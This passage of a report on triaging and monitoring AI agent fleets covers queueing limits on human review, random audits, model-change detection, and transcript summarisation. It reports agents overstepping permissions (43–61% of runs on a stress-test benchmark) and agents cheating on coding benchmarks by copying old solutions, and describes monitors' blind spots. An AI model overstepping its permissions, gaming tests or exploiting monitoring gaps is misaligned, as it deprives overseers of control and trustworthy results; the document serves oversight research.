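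Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, found that typical risk matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%. They can also rate a smaller risk above a larger one. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats his example of two fuel-leak hazards that a matrix ranks in the wrong order. Cox also showed that decisions based on a matrix can be worse than random if severe hazards tend to be rare and mild ones frequent.

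In *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) explain how a matrix can rate a smaller risk above a larger one. Suppose frequency and severity always add up to 0.75, and the matrix counts either one as high if it is above 0.5. A hazard with a frequency of 0.65 and a severity of 0.10 gets a medium rating because its frequency is high, but its risk, the product of the two, is 0.065. A hazard with a frequency of 0.35 and a severity of 0.40 gets a low rating, yet its risk is 0.14. In agent fleets, too, more severe failures are probably less frequent, because organisations put their strictest controls on the most dangerous actions.

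It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Vatanpour and colleagues tested a matrix on twelve infections that blood transfusions can transmit, using Canadian data in which severity and frequency had a correlation of −0.81. The low category covered a thousandfold range of risk, but every infection rated medium was riskier than every infection rated low. The matrix rated a smaller risk above a larger one only after the researchers added artificial data points, based on a curve fitted to the real ones. They recommend using matrices to inform decisions, but not to determine them.

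An organisation can keep the convenience of tiers by calculating scores and then dividing them into bands, for example below $1 a minute, $1 to $10, $10 to $100, and above $100. Rough estimates are enough to put most cases in the right band, and reviewers can still order cases within a band by score.

### How delay grows near full capacity

A good ranking doesn't help the cases at the bottom if the team can't keep up. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) states the basic condition: the number of cases multiplied by the review time each one needs must not exceed the reviewers' available time. A team just inside this limit can still have long delays. If it can review μ cases a day and λ arrive, the mean time from a case's arrival to the end of its review is

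1 / (μ − λ)

With capacity for 50 cases a day, the results are:

| Arrivals per day | Mean time to completion | Mean number of open cases |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.1 day | 4 |
| 48 | 0.5 day | 24 |
| 49.5 | 2 days | 99 |

The last step adds only 1.5 cases a day but quadruples the delay. Cases arrive unevenly, and a team with little spare capacity takes a long time to clear the backlog from a busy morning.

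The formula assumes that cases arrive at random and independently of each other, and that review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few very long ones. It treats the team as a single fast reviewer who takes one case at a time and doesn't choose cases by length. It also gives a long-run average, and at 49.5 arrivals a day the queue would need hundreds of days of steady conditions to settle there.

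Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a more general formula that allows for other patterns of review time. The mean wait before a review starts is

[ρ / (1 − ρ)] × [(1 + v²) / 2] × m

where ρ is the share of capacity in use, m the mean review time, and v the standard deviation of review times divided by their mean. Exponential review times have v = 1, which leads back to the simple formula once the review itself is added. At 48 arrivals a day the wait is then 0.48 days. If v is 2, because a few cases take a whole afternoon, the wait rises to 1.2 days with the same average review time.

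Having an AI model draft the verdicts can make reviews wait longer, even if it reduces the average time people spend on each one. Bartolucci and Vivo model a workflow in which AI drafts save time on most tasks, but some errors go unnoticed and later need lengthy repairs. In their example, AI help cuts the average human time per task from 60 to 51 minutes, but tasks wait longer than they would with manual work unless the manual team would be busy more than about 76% of the time.

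Alerts caused by the same change violate the assumption that cases arrive independently. Suppose a team can review 50 cases a day and 40 ordinary cases arrive daily. If a faulty update adds 100 more, the team has 10 reviews a day to spare and needs about ten days to clear them. With 48 ordinary arrivals a day, it needs about 50 days. Grouping the update's alerts into one case therefore shortens the queue far more than hiring another reviewer would.

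*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) gives a more extreme example. It cites figures from the AI developer Anthropic, whose staff read about 50 flagged transcripts a week. At that pace, they would need almost two years to clear an incident with 5,000 flags, though the paper acknowledges that they could work faster in an emergency. It also notes that harm continues until someone fixes the problem, which may be well after the review begins. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began to look three minutes later, but stopping the run took another 2.5 hours.

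### What thresholds, deferral and restriction cost

A team with too many cases can raise its threshold and accept the losses from the cases that now fall below it. Suppose each open case costs $20 a day on average. Cutting arrivals from 49.5 to 40 a day reduces the number of open cases from 99 to 4, which saves $1,900 a day. The team no longer reviews 9.5 cases a day, so the higher threshold saves money overall if those cases have an expected loss below $200 each. Some filtering is unavoidable at scale. Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, according to Pistillo and colleagues, and software filters and summarises them before people read 50 of them.

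Thresholds can also rise without anyone deciding to raise them. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, it pays to check a piece of work only if its probability of containing an error exceeds

θ / (κK)

where θ is the cost of using reviewer time, κ measures how quickly review finds errors, and K is the loss from an error that gets through. When the queue is long, each minute of review delays everyone else's cases, so θ rises. In one of their calculations, an increase in risky work raises this threshold from 11% to 33%. A reviewer would check something with a 25% risk in the calmer period but let it through in the busier one, when more of the work is dangerous. This follows from weighing costs and doesn't depend on tiredness or carelessness.

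Spending less time on each case can make reviews worse. *Flow-by-Flow* cites research on patent examiners whose promotions reduced the time they had for each application. They searched less and granted more patents, which were less valid on average.

While a deferred case waits, the agent keeps running. A case with a 10% chance of losing $2,000 a day has an expected cost of $200 for each day it waits. Deferring it can be worthwhile if a quieter period is coming. But if 52 cases arrive each day and the team can review only 50, the backlog grows by two a day and the lowest-ranked cases are never reviewed, so the team has raised its threshold for review without recording the change.

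An agent can also hand the tasks it is unsure about to people. *READY or Not* (2026), which tests whether agents are reliable enough for business use, shows how much the share of tasks handed over depends on the reviewers' success rate. Lowering the assumed rate from 90% to 80% raised the average share going to people by 23 percentage points, to 76%. At 80%, 311 of the 496 policies for dividing the work sent every task to a person.

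Automatic restriction stops or limits the agent until someone has reviewed it. Suppose an agent would lose h dollars a day if it were doing harm, and its normal work is worth w dollars a day. Restriction prevents an expected loss of ph a day and gives up w, so it is worthwhile if

p > w / h

The waiting time multiplies both sides, so it cancels out. A payments agent that could lose $20,000 a day and does $500 of useful work a day should stop once the probability of harm reaches 2.5%. A support agent that does equally valuable work but could lose at most $200 a day should keep running even if it is certainly faulty. Narrower restrictions have a lower w, so an organisation can justify them on weaker evidence. For example, it could require approval for transfers to new accounts and leave the rest of the agent's work alone. After a restriction, the organisation loses useful work while the case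 waits instead of risking harm, so the case's place in the queue should change.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a strict version for its test environments. When a classifier flags an attempt to break out, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The system in *Business Compromise Detection with Agentic AI and LLM-driven Knowledge Discovery* (2026) enforces its decisions on business accounts automatically, after a safeguard against false positives. A person reviews its decisions only for a subset of managed accounts, where a wrongful restriction would do the most damage. These accounts have the largest w, so the arrangement fits the inequality.

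### Errors among the low scores

If reviewers see only high-scoring sessions, they can't find out what happens in the others, and their findings can be badly misleading. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) shows this with constructed examples, which can be adapted to two agents. In this version, each agent's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and nearly all the sessions reviewers read come from the upper half. The first agent's chance of an error equals the session's score, so its true error rate is 50%, but reviewers find errors in about 75% of the sessions they read. The second agent always fails in the lower half, and in the upper half its chance of an error is 1 minus the score. Its true error rate is 62.5%, but reviewers find errors in only about 25% of the sessions they read. They would conclude that the first agent's error rate is three times the second's,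 although the second's is actually higher.

The problem grows if the organisation uses the reviewers' verdicts to improve the ranking. Suppose two departments' agents both make errors in 2% of sessions, and the team reads 900 sessions from the first department and 100 from the second. It finds 18 errors in the first and 2 in the second. If the ranking is based on error counts, the first department now appears nine times as risky, and the team reviews even more of its sessions. Using error rates instead of counts fixes this, but the team still doesn't learn about errors in the low-scoring sessions it never reads. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) finds the same problem in credit, financial auditing and content moderation. A lender, for example, never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

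*A note on efficient audit sample selection* (2021) proposes partly correcting a selective sample by adding cases until it resembles the whole population. This works only if the recorded characteristics explain why some cases were in the original sample. That condition fails when a reviewer picks sessions on a hunch, but random selection doesn't depend on it.

In a random audit, every session has a known chance of selection, so each sampled session represents a known number of sessions. Suppose 400 of the fleet's 40,000 daily sessions have high scores, and reviewers read them all and find 80 with serious errors. They also read a random 1% of the other 39,600, which is 396 sessions, and find two with serious errors. Each sampled session represents 100, so about 200 low-scoring sessions would have serious errors, more than twice as many as among the high-scoring ones. This estimate is rough,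 with a 95% confidence interval from about 25 to 720, but the team could not have made one from the high-scoring sessions alone.

*Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) recommends a similar division when an AI model labels records. People read every record that the model flags or marks as ambiguous, every record where another data field contradicts the model's label, and a random sample of the rest. They then use the share of labels they overturn in the sample to correct the records nobody read.

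An audit that finds no serious errors still puts an upper bound on how common they are. If a share r of all sessions contain a serious error, the chance that 300 random sessions contain none is (1 − r)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when r is 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or 0.99%, so finding none in 300 sessions gives a 95% upper bound of about 1%. At five minutes a session, the audit takes 25 hours. A bound of 0.1% would take about 250 hours.

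This bound applies to the fleet as a whole, where a 1% error rate across 40,000 daily sessions would still mean 400 sessions with errors a day. It barely limits the error rate of any single agent. The payments agent from the beginning has errors in 16 of its 40 daily sessions, but a fleet-wide sample of 300 sessions would have only an 11% chance of including one of them. An organisation should therefore sample more heavily from agents that can do serious damage, and weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

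The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every error in the sessions they read. If they miss half, the bound doubles to 2%. An organisation can measure how many errors reviewers miss by planting known errors among the sessions. Pistillo and colleagues compare this to airport security, where US authorities project images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray feeds.

Random audits take time away from the ranked queue. If the team reserves 5 of its 50 daily reviews for them, the mean time to completion at 40 arrivals a day doubles from 0.1 to 0.2 days. At 48 arrivals a day the queue would grow without limit, so the team would also have to raise its threshold. The audits are the only check on whether the threshold is in the right place, but a busy team may be tempted to cut them first because it wouldn't see the harm.

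### A central team or the agents' owners

The queue formula is a strong argument for a central review team. Suppose ten owners can each review 5 cases a day and receive 4. A case then takes an average of 1/(5 − 4), or one day, to get through each queue. If the owners pool their time, they can review 50 cases a day and receive 40, and the average falls to 0.1 day. Pooling helps because, with separate queues, one owner may have a backlog while another has nothing to do. A central team can also recognise a shared cause behind oddities that seem minor to each owner, and compare the stakes across departments. It has less reason to overlook a fault than an owner who is proud of the agent.

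The argument for having owners review their own agents is that they know what the agents are supposed to do. The finance agent's owner could have explained the payroll alert in a minute, while a central reviewer would have had to find her and ask. Owners also know which errors matter to their customers, and they can often fix the agent themselves.

This knowledge affects the speed of review, and a small difference in speed can change whether the central team is faster than the separate owners. If a lack of context makes the central team's reviews take 20% longer, its capacity falls from 50 to about 42 cases a day, and the mean time rises to 0.6 days. At 22% longer, it loses its advantage over the separate owners, and at 25% it can no longer keep up with incoming cases. These figures depend on how busy the reviewers are. If each owner received only 2 cases a day, the central team could take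 more than twice as long per case and still match them.

If owners investigate and a central team approves their conclusions, the central team may have little real influence. Pistillo and colleagues cite a 1997 paper by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole for the rule that people who approve proposals tend to accept what they receive. Central reviewers would therefore need to open some of the underlying sessions themselves, chosen at random.

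A central team should review cases with a shared cause, because only it can see all the agents involved. It should also choose which sessions to audit, because owners shouldn't make that choice for their own agents. Theory can't settle who should review alerts about a single agent, but an organisation could test this by sending a random half of these alerts to owners and the rest to the central team, with planted errors in both. It would then compare the minutes spent per case, the share of planted errors found and the time until each fault was fixed. If owners find about as many planted errors as the central team, and the central team needs much more time per case, owners should do these reviews. Owners' speed is no advantage if they dismiss many planted errors as harmless.

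## Experiments on detecting change in one agent

To rank its cases, an organisation has to estimate how likely each agent is to have changed, and the accuracy of that estimate is limited by the quality of the change signals. Researchers have tested three ways of producing these signals: repeating a fixed set of tests after an update, comparing the distribution of outputs before and after, and comparing live behaviour with a baseline. Most of the experiments used a model on its own, without an agent's instructions, tools and memory. They therefore give good evidence on how to detect a provider's changes to a model, but much weaker evidence on how to detect changes in an agent that have other causes.

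### Repeating a fixed test set

The simplest method is to ask the same set of questions again later. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou did this with GPT-4 in 2023 and found that the share of its code that ran as written had fallen from 52% to 10% in three months.

In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) propose using such tests to decide whether to adopt an update. The organisation sets limits for each kind of risk, for example that 95% of database code must pass its tests and that all structured output must be valid. It then runs the test set on the new version and holds the update back for review if any result is outside its limit.

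Chishti and colleagues tried this with 25 prompts on seven Claude models, running each prompt three to five times and grading much of the output by hand. Database and login functions stayed stable across models, but tasks with structured output did not. Opus 4.5, for instance, wrapped its answers in extra fields, which could break software that reads them. Averaging over all 25 prompts would have made this difference harder to see. They give no detection or false-alarm rate and acknowledge that they set their limits by intuition.

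So few runs can also mislead. A database function written by Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. Chishti and colleagues took this as a sign that the provider had silently changed the model. But a model that never changes and fails a test 10% of the time would still pass five runs and then fail at least one of the next five 24% of the time. To detect a fall in the pass rate from 95% to 85% with 80% probability, at a 5% false-alarm rate, an organisation would need about 140 independent runs on each version. It would need that many for each kind of risk, not just for the whole test set.

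### Comparing output distributions

Comparing distributions requires no grading. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, send the same prompts to a reference model and to the endpoint under test (the address where a provider serves a model), and collect about ten answers per prompt from each. They measure the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which both have the same token, a word or piece of a word. The distance between the two sets of answers is then

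similarity within set A + similarity within set B − 2 × similarity between A and B

where each term is an average over pairs of answers to the same prompt. If answers agree at 20 positions on average within each set, but at only 17 between the sets, the distance is 20 + 20 − 34 = 6. Two sets from the same model would have a distance near zero. To find out whether 6 could be chance, the tester can shuffle the answers between the sets many times and count how often the distance comes out at least as large.

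With 25 prompts and a 5% false-alarm rate, this test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for models that Gao and colleagues had watermarked or stored at lower numerical precision (a way for providers to save money). It detected every swap between different models, except for some pairs within the Llama family, where the rate was about 75%. In summer 2024, the researchers tested 31 commercial endpoints against Meta's published weights and flagged 11. Each audit cost less than $1.

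A flagged difference may not matter to users. Across pairs of endpoints, the distance accounted for only about 39% of the variation in the gap between their accuracy scores on coding problems. The test also performed less well in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), where it detected lower-precision versions of smaller models less than 20% of the time, and usually close to 5%, the rate expected by chance. Different serving software for the same model could also produce a large distance.

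In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) compared three methods on the same changes. They made 290 altered versions of five small open models by fine-tuning them, removing weights or adding noise, with changes ranging from tiny to drastic. One method repeatedly asks the model the same 100 multiple-choice algebra questions, and another is Gao and colleagues' test. Their own method sends the single letter "x" and records the probabilities that the model assigns to its possible first tokens. The table gives each method's AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen test of a changed model scores higher than one of an unchanged model. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

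| Method | AUC | Cost per year of hourly tests |
|---|---|---|
| 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Gao and colleagues' test | 0.670 | $146 |
| First-token probabilities | 0.915 | $0.14 |

The plain question set did almost as well as the best method, and their confidence intervals overlap. The two methods differ mainly in cost. However, only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return token probabilities.

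*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) gets around this by using prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely first token of the response. With its randomness set to the minimum, the model sometimes returns one token and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the model breaks the tie, and one of the tokens stops appearing. The researchers find these prompts by sending random inputs three times each and keeping those that give different answers. This took fewer than 1,500 requests on most commercial endpoints. The method was as accurate as tracking token probabilities, and cost a thirtieth as much as earlier tests that use only the model's output.

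Both teams also tested live services. The 2025 study polled 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 likely changes. At one provider, Fireworks, the rate was 2.2 changes per endpoint per year. The later study covered 131 endpoints from 34 providers. Working out how many detections were correct, and how many changes the tests missed, would require the providers' own records of changes. A monitor that runs every hour needs a strict threshold, since a 5% false-alarm rate would mean 438 false alarms per endpoint per year.

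These costs are trivial for a fleet because agents share models. If 1,000 agents use a dozen endpoints, the organisation can test the endpoints instead of the agents, and even asking the algebra questions daily would cost less than $200 a year. But the tests are so sensitive that many of the changes they find will make no difference to the agents' work. It therefore makes sense to follow up a detected change with a larger test set built from the agents' own tasks.

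### Comparing tool choices

Agents act through tools, so their choice of tools may be a better signal of change than their wording. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) offer a model several tools that do the same job, such as three ways to create a calendar entry, and record which one it picks. They repeat this 50 times for each of 20 situations and compare how often the model picks each tool with how often a reference model does. The 1,000 queries cost less than $1.

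This test distinguished all 630 pairs among 36 models and raised no false alarms on comparisons of a model with itself. Gao and colleagues' text-based test did equally well. Their results differed when Wang and colleagues kept the model the same and added a system prompt, a set of instructions placed ahead of the user's request. Across five small models and three prompts, the tool test raised one false alarm in 15 cases (7%), and Gao and colleagues' test raised ten (67%). For three of the five models, the text-based test raised a false alarm even when the system prompt was a single space. The 7% is a rough figure because, with only 15 cases, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.2% to 32%.

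Whether these are false alarms depends on what the organisation wants to know. Wang and colleagues want to detect when the provider has replaced the model. But if a provider quietly adds instructions that make a support agent refuse more requests, the organisation would want an alert even though the model is the same. Their test would probably miss this change unless the new instructions also affected which tools the model picks.

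The test can also miss partial changes. When GPT-5.4-mini secretly answered 60% of the requests meant for GPT-5.4, the test found no significant difference. A provider gradually moving traffic to a new version could therefore be more than halfway through before the test detected the change. Wang and colleagues also tried nine live endpoints. Their test flagged two and Gao and colleagues' test flagged eight, but nobody outside the providers knows which results were right.

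### Monitoring live behaviour

A test with prepared prompts can't detect that an agent has stored a misleading note in its memory, or that its users have started asking for something new. The organisation has to monitor real sessions to detect these changes, but this kind of monitoring has the least evidence behind it.

*Nautilus Compass* (Wang, 2026) describes a detector for coding agents that gradually forget what their users have told them. It scores the user's requests, not the agent's actions. It compares each request with a written list of good and bad working habits. One bad habit, for example, is assuming that a release succeeded without checking the live site. The score is the request's average similarity to the three closest good examples minus its average similarity to the three closest bad ones. The score therefore wouldn't change if an agent began deleting files without permission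 while its user's requests stayed the same. The baseline is also the written list rather than a record of the agent's past behaviour.

Wang reports an AUC of 0.83 on requests from real sessions in the abstract, but leaves the results for later in the section on that test. Wang also reports 0.92 on 100 invented requests, but acknowledges that this figure is inflated because some of the list's bad examples came from mistakes on those same requests. The best threshold classified only 84% of the invented requests correctly. If harmless requests were misclassified at the same rate as the rest, 16% of them would raise an alert, which is 6,400 a day in a fleet running 40,000 one-request sessions a day. In real use, automatic system messages caused many false alerts, and Wang estimates that filtering out these messages removed about 80% of all false alerts. Scoring a request takes only 0.16 seconds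 on an ordinary processor.

*Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) describes LivePlan, a system that monitors the actions of coding agents as they repair software. It uses fixed rules to detect when an agent submits a repair without testing it, repeats an action in a loop, or spends too many steps in a row on one phase of the work. The checks take a few milliseconds, and when one fires, a second model advises the agent. This raised the share of problems solved by 5 to 15 percentage points.

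The same rules would be far too noisy as alerts for human reviewers. They matched 86% of ordinary runs on one benchmark and 78% on another. On the second, the agents solved about half the problems, so at least 28% of runs matched a rule and still succeeded. The limit of seven consecutive steps came from earlier runs, in which the longest phase averaged 5.6 steps when the agent succeeded and 7.6 when it failed. These averages are close, so one long phase is only weak evidence that a run will fail.

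### Overstepping is not the same as changing

*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses "drift" to mean that an agent goes beyond what its task permits, for example by searching a manager's mailbox when the user only asked for a follow-up email. An agent that has done this since its first day counts as drifting in this sense, although its behaviour hasn't changed from its baseline.

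Cao and colleagues built a benchmark of 648 tasks, each with a permitted route and a tempting forbidden shortcut. An automatic check required at least two of eight trial runs of each task to include a forbidden step. The developers revised and retested tasks that failed this check, and people looked at those that kept failing. The most capable models overstepped in 43% to 61% of runs. Because the tasks were built and selected to make agents overstep, an organisation can't use these rates to estimate how often its own agents do. Cao and colleagues describe the benchmark as a stress test for this reason.

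It could still serve as a fixed test set. Each model's overall rate had a standard deviation below two percentage points across repeated runs, so a ten-point rise after an update would be hard to explain by chance. But Cao and colleagues count only the forbidden tool calls they listed in advance, so an agent that oversteps in a new way would look compliant.

The benchmark also shows why a monitor should record completed work alongside violations. When Cao and colleagues made one model plan all its steps before acting, its rate of overstepping fell from 61% to 8%. But among the runs that stayed within bounds, the share that completed the task fell from 94% to 23%. A fleet view with only the overstepping rate would show a large improvement and hide the drop in task completion.

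### Rules, learned baselines and declared changes

In the refund example from the first section, the record of the model update identifies all 200 affected agents before any of them handles a customer, but it doesn't show which 30 now behave dangerously. Such records also miss changes that nobody declared.

A fixed rule that forbids refunds without an order lookup would catch the first unchecked refund. It needs no history, so it works on an agent's first day and would also catch an agent that had never checked orders. However, somebody has to think of the rule in advance, and it can become wrong when the correct procedure changes. A rule that required an order lookup in every session would also flag the 170 harmless agents, because they already have the order details.

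A learned baseline would show that lookups had fallen even if nobody had anticipated unchecked refunds. But it needs time and enough earlier sessions, and it treats whatever the agent did at the start as normal, so it would miss an agent that had paid refunds without checks from the beginning.

No published experiment described here uses rules, declared changes and baselines together on the same agents, so how much each adds to the others is unknown. Their weaknesses differ enough that an organisation should use all three. It should write rules for the few actions that could do serious damage, use declared changes to decide when to run tests and which agents to compare, and rely on baselines to detect what nobody anticipated.

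### Putting agents' scores on one scale

Ranking agents by their scores doesn't work, because a score that is normal for one agent can be alarming for another. On the harder of their two benchmarks, Liu and colleagues found loops of repeated thoughts or actions in 95.5% of runs with the model DeepSeek-V3, but in only 10.3% with MiniMax-M2.5.

Suppose an organisation has one coding agent on each model, with normal rates of 95% and 10%. Today each agent has 40 sessions:

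| Agent | Normal rate | Sessions with loops today | Chance of at least this many if unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (DeepSeek-V3) | 95% | 38 of 40 | 68% |
| B (MiniMax-M2.5) | 10% | 12 of 40 | 0.04% |

A list sorted by raw scores puts agent A first, although it is behaving as usual. Agent B has three times its normal number of loops, which would happen by chance on about one day in 2,600. *Calibration* converts each raw score into a quantity that means the same for every agent, such as the probability in the last column, and ranking the agents by that probability puts B first.

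The conversion is only as reliable as the baseline. If B's normal rate of 10% came from just 40 earlier sessions, the comparison would be between 4 sessions with loops in 40 and 12 in 40. Two such samples from an unchanged agent would show an increase this large about 2.4% of the time, which is 60 times as often as the table indicates. In a fleet of 1,000 agents, this would happen to many of them every day. A baseline can also become outdated. If agent A moved to MiniMax-M2.5, its loops would probably become much rarer. A return to 38 in 40 would then be a serious warning, but it would look normal against the old baseline.

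The triage score needs the probability that the agent has changed, which the calibrated figure does not give. The organisation can estimate this probability from reviewers' past verdicts. If they confirmed a real change in 30 of the last 100 alerts with a chance probability near 0.04%, the organisation can start from an estimate of 30% for agent B. It should check this estimate separately for each kind of agent, because reviewers may confirm far more of these alerts for coding agents than for payments agents.

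## Tests of automated summaries of agent activity

A well-calibrated score can put the right agents at the top of the queue, but a reviewer still has to find out what they did. If a change affects 200 agents that each run 40 sessions a day, there could be up to 8,000 sessions a day to review. An organisation can have AI models read and summarise the sessions. Researchers have mostly tested whether such summaries describe single sessions or topics correctly. There is much less evidence on whether their statements about change are true.

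### Summaries of summaries

Anthropic needed summaries of this kind in October 2024, when it released a version of its model Claude that could operate a computer. A request to click a button on a website may be an ordinary software test, but thousands of them may be a click farm that defrauds advertisers. A monitor that scores each request separately can't tell the difference. In February 2025, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, described Anthropic's solution:

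1. A model reads one interaction, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, and summarises it in a few hundred. The summary covers what the user wanted and any effects in the real world.
2. A model reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and reports what kinds of use they show and what harm they might do.
3. The model assigns a harm tier, using definitions and examples in its instructions. The tier determines which reports go to a person.
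4. The report cites representative interactions.
5. A person reads the report and, if it seems to show a violation, checks the cited interactions and a random sample of others.

The instructions also tell the model to flag clear harms that the definitions don't mention. It flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which nobody had listed.

Anthropic staff compared the first-level summaries, written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new), with the original interactions. They rated 96% of the summaries accurate enough and 98% complete enough to judge harm. For the higher-level reports, Sumers and colleagues say they measured precision (the share of flagged users whom reviewers confirmed as harmful) and recall (the share of harmful users whom the reports flagged), but publish neither figure. Their review procedure would also tend to overestimate recall, because reviewers opened the interactions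 only when the report already looked bad.

To monitor a fleet, this method would have to group by agent instead of by user, which Sumers and colleagues did not test. They were looking for people who misuse a model, but a fleet monitor also has to find agents that make mistakes during ordinary work. If the 98% figure still held, 800 of the fleet's 40,000 daily summaries would leave out something important.

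The fleet would also need more levels of summaries. At 300 tokens per summary, one agent's week takes up 84,000 tokens, which a model can read at once. One day of the whole fleet takes up 12 million tokens, so a model would have to summarise the agent reports again and might leave out more details.

### Patterns across many sessions

Anthropic built another system, Clio, to find patterns across many users (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). A model answers a fixed question about each conversation, such as what the user asked for. Software then groups similar answers into clusters, and a second model gives each cluster a title and a description.

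Clio put 94% of 19,476 invented conversations with known topics in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Staff also checked its summaries of 200 real conversations and found 96% accurate. Most of the errors were in long conversations about several topics, where the summary left out some of the user's requests. Agents' sessions are often long and varied, so summaries of them could leave out requests more often.

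Clio can find problems that no single conversation reveals. It identified a network of accounts that all asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic, although none of the conversations broke a rule on its own. In a fleet, it might find that 30 agents have started giving customers the same wrong answer because they all read the same faulty document. This would probably be affordable. Tamkin and colleagues estimate a cost of $49 for 100,000 short conversations. At the same prices, 40,000 sessions a day of 28,000 tokens each would cost just under $300 a day.

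Tamkin and colleagues also warn that Clio is not useful for finding rare patterns, such as a single case of extreme misuse. In its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), Anthropic warns that running Clio, now renamed Anthropic Insights, twice on the same data produces different clusters. If a fleet monitor clusters Monday's and Tuesday's sessions separately, a cluster can grow by 30% even though no agent has changed. Anthropic recommends measuring how common something is by sorting sessions into fixed categories, and using the clusters only to understand what each category contains.

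The question given to the model needs a "nothing notable" option, because a model that has to name a problem in every conversation will report one even where there is none. *AgentHabit* (2026) includes such an option in its instructions for comparing transcripts of the same task, which require every category to have a "not applicable" label and a rule for when to use it. Cluster titles also tend to be exaggerated, for example by describing agreement with a user as "uncritical sycophancy". The published accuracy figures cover only questions about topics, so an organisation can't rely on them when it asks whether its agents were careless.

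### Comparing groups of agents

Clustering shows what agents do. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) compares groups of agents directly, so that a reviewer can see what some of them do differently. The tool splits each session into single actions and has a model summarise each one, leaving out the details of the task. It places similar actions close together on a map and highlights the areas where one group has more actions than the others. It can also list actions for review, favouring those areas while keeping the selection varied.

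Zhong and colleagues tested the tool on three sets of coding sessions in which some agents had cheated. In one set, Commit0, agents had copied the solutions from old versions of the code. Nobody had known about this copying before. After the benchmark's maintainers removed those versions, the score of one model, MiniMax-M2.5, fell from 50.0% to 18.8%. A reviewer following the tool's list would reach the first confirmed case of cheating after an average of 1, 4 and 3 actions in the three sets, compared with 6, 91 and 29 with random selection.

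The comparison between groups explains only part of this gain. Without it, the average rose from 4 to 62 actions in one set, but only from 3 to 4 in another and not at all on Commit0. The tests measure only how soon a reviewer finds the first case, not how many kinds of cheating the tool misses or how many harmless differences a reviewer would have to read about in a fleet where nothing is wrong.

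In the running example, a reviewer who compares the updated support agents with the rest should look for actions that are more common in either group. The new version's fault is that it skips the order lookup, so the lookup would show up as more common among the old agents.

Asking a model to describe the change in words is less reliable. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adapted Anthropic's method to 900 transcripts of an agent learning to play the board game Diplomacy. One model summarised each game and then each batch of games. Another read the batch summaries and listed 14 ways the agent's behaviour had changed during training. Three experts rated these claims on whether they would want to explore them further, giving an average of 0.90 out of 1.

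Yan and colleagues then tested whether the claims were informative. They showed models two short excerpts, one from early and one from late in training, and asked which came first, with and without one of the claims as a hint. Only 3 of the 14 claims significantly improved the answers. In a similar test with 32 people, only one of the summariser's claims helped.

A claim about long-term strategy may be true but impossible to see in a 250-token excerpt, so the 11 of 14 claims that failed this test aren't necessarily false. Claims from a different method, which picked up small habits such as posing as Napoleon, passed 26 times out of 29. The failures still show that experts' approval is weak evidence that a described change is real, so a fleet monitor should check each claimed change against measurements.

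### Searching old sessions with a new question

After an incident, an organisation knows what to look for and wants to search thousands of stored sessions for it. In *Write Once, Check Many*, Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues (2026) had a model write a factual record, or ledger, of each of 900 agent sessions, without telling it which rules they would check later. A second copy of the model, without access to the session, then checked the ledger against one rule, such as a ban on emailing addresses the user hadn't mentioned.

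The model was significantly more accurate with ledgers than with full transcripts on four of eight sets of rules, with no significant difference on the other four. For one group of long sessions, writing the ledgers and using them to check eight rules took about a fifth of the tokens needed to reread the transcripts for each rule. For a single rule, using ledgers took slightly more tokens than rereading, so they saved tokens only from the second rule onwards. The ledgers worked badly when the evidence was in long outputs from computer use or in the content of messages, and when they didn't record who had taken each action.

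Other tools have less published evidence of accuracy. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has three models read each evaluation transcript and look for cheating. Each model gives a confidence score from 1 to 10 and cites the relevant messages by number, and CAISI reports cases with an average score of at least 5. CAISI's description of the tool includes no error rates. Transluce, an AI research organisation, reports that its transcript tool, Docent, found agents failing security tasks because software packages were missing. Adding the packages raised GPT-4o's success rate from 68.6% to 78%. A fleet monitor could easily misclassify this kind of fault as a change in the agent.

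An organisation has to measure the error rate of its own tool. *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, recommends reading some transcripts by hand before designing an automated check, then comparing some of its results with human judgments. For subjective questions, such as whether an output was harmful, several reviewers may be needed to reveal disagreements.

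### An example fleet summary

Reviewers could use the two-line summary from the first section to decide where to look, but not to judge how far to trust it. The fuller version below is for the same Monday, and all its figures are invented. It covers 37,600 sessions from the 940 agents that could be measured, out of the organisation's 1,000 listed agents.

| | Refunds without checks | Payroll files | Fewer order lookups |
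|---|---|---|---|
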